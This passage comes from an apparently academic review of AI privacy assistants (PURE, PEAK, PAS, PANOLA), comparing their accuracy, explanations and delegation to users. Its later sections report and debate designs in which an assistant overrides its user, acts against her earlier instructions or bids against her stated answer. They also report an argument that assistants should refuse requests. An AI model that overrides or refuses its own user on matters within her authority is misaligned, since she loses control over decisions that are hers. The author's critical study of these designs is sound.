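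Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, deriving the method from a generalised form of Bayesian statistics. In their account, the uncertainty describes how spread out the possible class probabilities are under one fixed model, and leaves out doubt about the model itself. They accept that it does not vanish with unlimited data. In their experiments it closely followed two established measures of spread, but this is weak support because all three are calculated from the same network outputs.

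Others defend evidential learning as a rule of thumb. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) reach this conclusion in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* about the version that predicts numbers instead of categories, and *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) treats the method the same way when modelling clicks on search results. PURE's uncertainty also seems best seen as a rule of thumb. It is useful for choosing which images to delegate to the user, but the user shouldn't read a score of 0.7 as a 70% probability.

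### Later results in image privacy prediction

PURE's 89% was similar to other results published on PicAlert at the time. More recent work often uses PrivacyAlert, another set of Flickr images, a quarter of which are private. *PrivLEX* (Baranouskaya and Cavallaro, 2026) compares several systems on PrivacyAlert. The paper's own system, also called PrivLEX, scores an image against 131 kinds of personal data, taken from a vocabulary based on European law, and uses those scores to predict whether the image is private.

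| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Private recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate classifier | 89% | 83% | 73% |
| PrivLEX | 87% | 83% | 76% |
| PEAK | 85% | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| Labelling everything public | 75% | 50% | 0% |

The 89% in this table can't be compared directly with PURE's, because PURE was tested on about equal numbers of private and public images. The labels also mean different things. PicAlert's annotators considered whether they would show a picture to the whole world. Xompero and Cavallaro note that PrivacyAlert's annotators had to imagine uploading a picture to a social network, and their options included sharing it only with trusted people or with anyone in the network.

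GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2024, found more of the private images than any other system in the table, but it also labelled about a quarter of the public ones private. Smaller general-purpose models did worse. In *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025) tested three open models that take both images and text, without training them for the task. On a mix of images from PicAlert and another set, the models were 58% to 73% accurate, while a small specialised network reached 83%. One of the three gave no clear answer for 92% of the images when asked a plain yes-or-no question, which makes it no more useful than an assistant that delegates nearly every decision to the user.

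Results also depend on the prompt. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025) reports that adding a list of privacy categories to the prompt helped one open model and hurt another. These models are all far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what a general model could do now.

Pei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *PriCBMs* that labelling an image private or public tells people too little about the actual risk, so they predict which kinds of private information it contains. Their system first matches the image with short descriptions of visual cues and then derives the categories from the matches, which lets a user check the basis for a prediction. By contrast, when PURE delegates an image, the user learns that PURE is uncertain but not why, and she has to work out for herself what might be private about the picture. PEAK can later supply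 a second opinion on such images.

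## Assistants that explain, decide for or overrule the user

In her 2024 lecture, Yolum names five phrases that an AI system should be able to say if people are to trust it, and connects each to her group's research. PURE's delegation is her example of "I don't know", and PEAK's topic-based explanations are her example of "Here is why". "I got this" describes an assistant that works out which rules fit a situation and acts on them. Yolum cites an earlier system, TURP, but PAS, from 2022, has the same aim. "Fair enough" describes assistants that argue or negotiate over a group photo and sometimes give way to one another. "With all due respect" means disagreeing with the user, and the examples are PELTE and PANOLA.

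Delegation leaves the decision with the user, and an explanation helps her judge a recommendation. The other phrases describe behaviour that reduces her control. As Yolum describes it, an assistant that has "got this" may act against the user's earlier instructions. One that disagrees "with all due respect" may override her to protect her privacy. "Fair enough" can mean that other people's wishes take priority over hers.

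### PEAK: reasons a user can read

PEAK labels an image private or public and gives its reasons as a few topics, such as "Child" or "Nature". In *PEAK*, Ayci, Özgür and colleagues (2023) trained and tested it on as many PicAlert images as PURE used, each with 20 Clarifai tags. To find the topics, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of images and tags by two smaller tables. One shows how strongly each image belongs to each topic, and the other shows how strongly each tag does. They chose 20 topics rather than ten because the tags within a topic were more alike and the topics overlapped less. They named the topics by hand, using "Nature", for example, for the topic whose main tags are "tree", "park", "wood", "nature" and "outdoors".

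A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicts the privacy label from the topics. It was 88% accurate and correctly identified 90% of the private images. It used only 20 numbers per image and did about as well as PURE's neural network.

To explain a prediction, PEAK calculates how far each topic pushed it towards private or public. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. PEAK turns these values into shares of the total and checks the image against four patterns, in this order:

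| Pattern | Condition | Topics shown to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | One topic has a share above 0.7 | That topic |
| Opposing | Topics on both sides have shares of at least 0.2 | Those for and against |
| Collaborative | Topics on one side add up to at least 0.8 | The top three on that side |
| Weak | None of the above | The top three overall |

In one opposing explanation, the user reads that an image is public because it is related to "Design", even though it is also related to "Child", which signals private. A diagram shows which of the image's tags belong to each topic.

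PEAK's explanations are easy to read partly because they leave things out. The absence of a topic from an image can affect the prediction, but Ayci and colleagues consider this too confusing to show. PEAK might label a landscape public mainly because it contains no people, and then explain the label by mentioning trees and sky.

In an online study, 57 people rated explanations for 16 images. Two of the explanations were deliberately irrelevant, and Ayci and colleagues excluded the 12 people who failed to spot them. The other 45 gave average scores of 3.88 out of 5 for sufficient detail, 3.62 for satisfaction and 3.80 for understanding why the image had its label. They strongly agreed that the explanation was understandable in more than half of their answers for public images, compared with about 30% for private ones. Opposing explanations scored only 3.47 for understanding.

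These scores show that people mostly liked the explanations, but the study didn't test whether explanations help people notice a wrong label, which a user has to do before she can override it. The excluded respondents are a reason to doubt that they help, since about a fifth of the original group didn't notice when explanations had nothing to do with the picture.

PEAK can also reduce the number of questions PURE asks. At an uncertainty threshold of 0.7, PURE delegates 1,695 of the 5,000 test images to the user. The combined system consults PEAK about these images first. It accepts PEAK's answer only for combinations of pattern and label on which PEAK was more than 85% accurate in training, and only if that accuracy differed by less than five points between uncertain images and images in general. The only combinations that qualified were dominant-private and collaborative-private, so PEAK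 spares the user a question only when it labels an image private.

This settled 542 images and cut the share delegated to the user from 34% to 23%. Accuracy on the images the assistants labelled fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.9%. That is about 37 extra mistakes, or one for every 15 images the user no longer had to decide. It is unclear whether "private" in these combinations means PEAK's prediction or the annotators' label. Only the prediction would be available in real use, so if Ayci and colleagues sorted the images by the annotators' labels, the result is too optimistic.

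The user still has to decide about the other 1,153 images. PEAK sends PURE an explanation with its label, and PURE could show the user this explanation when it leaves a decision to her. She would then see what might be private about the image, but the study did not test this.

### PAS: deciding from past situations

Kökciyan and Yolum (2022), in *Taking Situation-Based Privacy Decisions*, designed PAS to handle requests from internet-connected devices. Suppose a department store wants to use presence sensors to find out when it needs fewer staff, but doesn't tell customers how long it will keep the data. If a customer has never been in the store before, her assistant has no past experience with the sensor to use. PAS instead uses her previous responses in similar contexts.

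Kökciyan and Yolum derived the contexts from 366 written scenarios instead of defining them in advance. They converted the scenarios into numerical vectors and grouped similar ones, which produced four contexts. These broadly cover non-personal data, sensitive data used for identification, data collection with a stated benefit to the user, and data collection with details left unspecified. Location alone did not determine the context, since libraries appeared in all four.

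For each context, PAS counts how often the user has allowed and refused data collection. It converts the counts into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, as PURE does with its evidence, but its formula keeps uncertainty higher when the counts are nearly equal. The trust value for a context is the belief plus part of the uncertainty. A classifier then estimates the degree to which a new request belongs to each context, and PAS averages the trust values, weighted by these degrees. If the result is above 0.5, PAS allows the request.

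Here is the calculation for the store and two participants:

| Context | Degree | First participant: allowed/refused | Trust | Second participant: allowed/refused | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-personal data | 0.40 | 44/4 | 0.84 | 42/6 | 0.79 |
| Unspecified collection | 0.36 | 70/80 | 0.41 | 48/101 | 0.27 |
| Stated benefit | 0.16 | 6/8 | 0.39 | 3/11 | 0.19 |
| Identification | 0.08 | 13/25 | 0.29 | 0/38 | 0.05 |
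| Weighted average | | | 0.56 | | 0.45 |

PAS allows the request for the first participant and refuses it for the second, and both decisions match what the participants said they wanted. If it had used only the most likely context, it would have allowed the request for both.

PAS asks the user only if one context has a degree above 0.5 and her record in that context is mixed, meaning that the gap between belief and disbelief is smaller than a set conflict threshold. The store request has no context above 0.5, so PAS decides it alone, even though 0.56 and 0.45 are both borderline. PAS never asks about requests that fall between several contexts, though they seem like good ones to ask about.

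PAS also adds each decision to its record, whether the user or PAS made it. If PAS wrongly allows a request, that decision counts as a reason to allow the next request. If the user never checks, PAS could end up learning largely from its own decisions.

Kökciyan and Yolum tested PAS on survey answers from 25 people, each of whom had judged 14 scenarios. Since this was too little to learn from, they gave each person's assistant 250 past decisions from other people with similar levels of privacy concern. With a conflict threshold of 0.4, the averages were:

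| Participants | Accuracy without asking | Questions asked, out of 14 | Accuracy with asking | Accuracy on PAS's own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 who shared most | 41% | 4.8 | 68% | 51% |
| 16 in the middle | 57% | 4.3 | 74% | 62% |
| 4 who shared least | 83% | 4.5 | 89% | 84% |

The accuracy with asking includes the user's own answers, which are correct by definition. The last column, calculated from the other figures, leaves them out. PAS chose its questions well for the people who shared most, because it would have been wrong on nearly 80% of those questions had it not asked. For the people who shared least, it would have been wrong on only about 20%, hardly more than on their scenarios in general.

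The people who shared most had each allowed more than 66% of the requests, so an assistant that allowed every request would have been more accurate for them than PAS, which was 41% accurate. Kökciyan and Yolum suggest that these users need a lower threshold for allowing data collection. They acknowledge that the borrowed decisions probably also hurt accuracy. In the University of Edinburgh's *Nadin Kökciyan and collaborator propose personal privacy assistants*, Kökciyan names real-world deployment as the next step.

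### PANOLA: bidding over a shared photo

A group photo affects the privacy of everyone in it, so no single user's preference can settle whether to post it. In *PANOLA*, Ulusoy and Yolum (2022) let the assistants of the people in the photo decide by auction. Each assistant bids points for or against sharing, and the side with the higher total wins. An assistant whose bid changes the outcome loses points as a tax, which discourages exaggerated bids and leaves it with fewer points for later photos with the same people. Ulusoy's doctoral thesis, *Privacy in Collaborative Systems* (2022), describes the method in detail.

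In Ulusoy's example, Alice, Bob, Dave and Emma want to keep a photo private and Carol wants to post it. When users have to bid for themselves, Alice and Emma don't bother, Bob bids for sharing by mistake, and Carol wins. When assistants bid for them after 20 earlier auctions, the four bids for privacy are 10, 7, 13 and 11 points against Carol's 16, and the photo stays private.

PANOLA learns these bids from the user's answers and from the results of earlier auctions. Before each auction, it asks her whether she wants to share the photo. Its confidence that she prefers a given outcome is:

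confidence = (1 − e^(−n/10)) × share of her answers favouring that outcome

Here n is the number of answers so far. The confidence is about 0.1 after one answer, and about 0.5 for not sharing after ten answers, eight of them against sharing. PANOLA then scores each possible range of bids. A range scores well if the assistant won with earlier bids in it and spent little, and if it fits the current confidence, so the assistant bids low at first and higher as it learns what its user wants.

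Ulusoy tested PANOLA on simulated users with different levels of privacy knowledge and motivation. An assistant succeeded when it bid for its user's true preference and won the auction. Assistants that did not learn had success rates ranging from 4% for the least knowledgeable and motivated users to 42% for the most. A PANOLA assistant bidding against assistants that did not learn succeeded about 76% of the time for every type of user. When all users had PANOLA, the success rate was between 64% and 70%.

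Much of the improvement came from PANOLA's ability to bid without an answer from its user. The assistants that didn't learn bid only when their users answered, which the least motivated users did one time in ten. Learning was also easier in the simulation than it would be in practice. Simulated users who lacked knowledge answered at random when they did not know, so their mistakes tended to cancel out. A real person who misunderstands who can see her photos may give the same wrong answer every time, and PANOLA would learn it as her preference.

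The lecture describes PANOLA as checking whether its user's choices match other people's and able to override her if they don't. Ulusoy's algorithm has no such step. It treats the user's answer as evidence about what she wants rather than as an instruction, so it can bid against her latest answer if that conflicts with her earlier ones. This is a kind of override, but it is based on her own answers. A separate setting makes PANOLA more likely to go along with the group, which may mean sharing a photo she wanted to keep private. Ulusoy also allows for a version that only suggests a bid for the user to approve, though the others can still outbid her.

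PANOLA also creates sensitive data. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, point out that the tests of PANOLA and PURE do not establish any privacy guarantees for what the assistants learn. In PANOLA, co-owners cannot see one another's bids, but the social network runs the auction. It could learn which photos people most want to hide, which would bring back the surveillance problem.

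### When should an assistant override its user?

An assistant can take over a decision without formally overriding the user. If she never looks at the settings PELTE recommends, PELTE has in effect decided for her. PURE at least makes her aware that there is a decision to make.

Yolum argues that privacy assistants should do more than copy their users. Some users know little about privacy and don't want to learn, so an assistant that faithfully copied them would be just as uninformed. Yolum also argues that people's requests can harm others, and that an assistant should then refuse them.

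The argument from harm to others is the stronger one. If a photo shows other people, they have a claim too, and it seems reasonable to hold the photo back until they have had a say. If only the user's own privacy is at stake, overriding her assumes that her choice is a mistake, and her disagreement with society is weak evidence of that. A woman who posts about her cancer treatment to encourage other patients is doing something most people would not, but she may have thought about it much more carefully than they have. Overriding her would also break Kurtan and Yolum's requirement that an assistant follow its own user's preferences.

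An assistant also can't easily tell which users are uninformed. Ulusoy's simulation uses personas from research by Dupree and colleagues, in which 23% of people know little about privacy and have little motivation to manage it. Another 21% are "lazy experts", who know a lot but make little effort. Both groups would rarely answer an assistant's questions. The lazy experts might welcome an assistant that makes routine decisions, but they don't need one that corrects them.

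Kökciyan and Yolum cite a 2020 study by Colnago and colleagues as showing that users welcome assistants that make some decisions for them. This gives some support to an assistant like PAS, but users who agree to let an assistant make some decisions have not necessarily agreed to let it reverse their own. When PAS did not ask users, it disagreed in 59% of scenarios with the people who shared most, so if it had been able to override them, it would often have done so wrongly.

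A milder option is for the assistant to hold back a post, explain why, and let the user publish it anyway. This fits Yolum's suggestion that an assistant should disagree and decline to act. Holding back a post would work only if the user understood the explanation well enough to judge it. But PEAK's explanations were least clear for private images, which such an assistant would hold back.
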